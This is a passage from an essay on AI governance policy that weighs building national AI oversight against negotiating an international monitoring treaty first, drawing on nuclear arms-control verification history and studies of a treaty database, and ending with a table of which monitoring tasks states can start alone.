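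The first result is less striking than it sounds, because a treaty that lets inspectors in almost always makes states declare what there is to inspect. Access and burden would therefore rise together even under a perfectly fair treaty. The coding also records whether a mechanism exists, but not which states it burdens. By this measure the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild, as the team acknowledges, although it requires inspections in most countries and exempts the weapons of five. The team's best example of concentrated power therefore comes from history rather than from its data.

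The study was also done quickly. Teams had 48 hours to produce a report of four to eight pages, according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, an organiser's account. The other analyses of the database came from a separate event at which more than 20 teams worked for two days, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. The centre, at Uppsala University, maintains the database. Its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists the papers introducing the database as forthcoming or under review.

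Categories can also be loose. Wan and colleagues describe verified compliance as checking by an independent body, but they include in that category missile treaties under which the two superpowers checked each other. Their finding that nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight is probably more reliable, because it is easier to tell whether a treaty has any checks than to grade them.

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues count 99 comparable verification mechanisms in 31 of the 128 agreements. Their results partly weaken the hackathon team's warning. International bodies run only 21% of the mechanisms but nine of the 13 that allow challenge inspections, and their inspectors tend to have access to wider areas. The two results may be compatible, because many treaties among large groups have no inspection at all, which lowers the average, while those that created an inspectorate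 gave it substantial powers. However, 13 mechanisms is a very small sample, and states have hardly ever used some of these inspection rights.

For a small country, then, a common inspectorate could be the only way to get a powerful one inspected. This is the best argument about power for building the treaty first. But the argument depends on the voting rules, and MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto.

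A network of separate national deals instead favors governments that can choose among partners. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich states moved the dispute over intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. A government with ten possible partners can do much the same with monitoring. Building national capacity first helps with this, because a country can challenge a finding only if someone on its side understands the evidence. The Australian committee that questioned Anthropic had no records it could use to mount such a challenge. Even a small national team would have helped it more than another seat at a meeting.

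Unequal arrangements may also break down. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and built a bomb. A state that felt excluded from AI monitoring could similarly decide to host developers who wanted to avoid it, leaving a gap in coverage.

### Building both at once

Building national oversight and a treaty at the same time avoids the longest delay and lets negotiators learn from working regulators. Chennery and colleagues recommend a version of this approach, in which governments begin with bilateral agreements and direct oversight of AI laboratories while they prepare an international inspectorate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), drawing on the history of nuclear treaties, similarly advises states to build an initial, incomplete verification system, with legal authorities and precedents that would let them close its gaps quickly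 once the political will exists.

The main objection is that both efforts would need the same people. CAISI is already short of testers, and any who spend a month preparing for talks can't test models during that time. Cihon and colleagues warn that trying to create a central institution can also use up scarce political attention. Governments that divide their staff and attention this way might end up with a weak regulator and a vague treaty.

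Early talks could be small enough to avoid much of this. The seismologists in Geneva showed that experts can agree on technical methods without a summit, and a few experts can do the same for counting training compute. Research can proceed alongside the talks and has to start soon anyway, because Baker and colleagues conclude that states cannot confidently verify rules on large-scale AI until engineers solve several open problems. A government that already employs technical experts could begin now, but one that does not should probably hire them before it sends a delegation.

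Simultaneous building can also fail if officials prepare for the wrong agreement. If they spend three years registering chips and the treaty then restricts AI agents, much of the register will be irrelevant. Powers that suit many possible treaties, such as access to company records, are safer to develop than equipment that suits only one.

### Which tasks can start nationally

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer a way to divide the work. They identify four factors that give states a reason to govern something internationally:

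- cross-border externalities, when harm from one country falls on another
- regulatory arbitrage
- uneven governance capacity, when some states cannot do the job alone
- interoperability, when national systems must work together

International governance had strong benefits in five of the nine policy areas assessed on these factors: oversight of computing providers, methods for tracing the origin of content, model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management procedures. The benefits were lower or mixed for the other four areas, which were data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution and bias reduction. The Centre for Future Generations, which worked on the report, says in a summary that these four areas can stay national or need less international governance.

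Three of the five areas where international governance has strong benefits (computing providers, evaluations and incidents) are central to monitoring. But a task can benefit from international governance without starting with a treaty. For example, a state can require its companies to report incidents now, and the reports become more valuable when other states use the same definitions.

Chip distribution's low ranking is harder to reconcile with treaty designs that depend on tracking chips. However, the factors cover general reasons to cooperate, not what a state needs to know about a rival. A chip register may be essential for checking a limit on training even if it adds little to ordinary regulation.

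Sorting the tasks by what must be common from the start goes a step further than Dennis and colleagues do.

| Task | What a state can start alone | What needs early agreement | Main reason to agree early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Recording the type, number, place and owner of chips | Units and identifiers | Interoperability |
| Reports of training runs | A legal duty to report the compute used | How to count linked sites and further training | Interoperability and arbitrage |
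| Oversight of cloud providers | Identity checks and record-keeping | Minimum rules in the main host countries | Arbitrage |
| Model tests | Hiring testers and securing access to models | Methods and the reporting of results | Uneven capacity and interoperability |
| Incident reports | A duty, a deadline and a staffed office | Definitions and an emergency contact in each state | Cross-border harm |
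| Inspections between rivals | Trained staff and practice at home | Access rules and jointly designed equipment | Distrust, which the four factors leave out |
| Limits on training | Only limits a state would keep whatever its rival did | The limit, the checks and the response to a breach | Fear of one-sided restraint |

For most of these tasks, the early agreement covers words, units and contacts, which officials can settle without a treaty. Inspections and limits are the exceptions. A state can practise for both on its own, but its rival will not trust a seal it had no part in designing, and a limit that only one state adopts may not last.

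Cihon and colleagues propose three questions for judging whether scattered institutions are working, and governments could ask them about national monitoring every year. Do the national rules contradict one another? Are regulators taking steps to work together? Does someone fill gaps when they appear? Trade rules did eventually converge from many separate agreements, but that took decades. If the answers stay bad for even two or three years, the case for a central body becomes much stronger.
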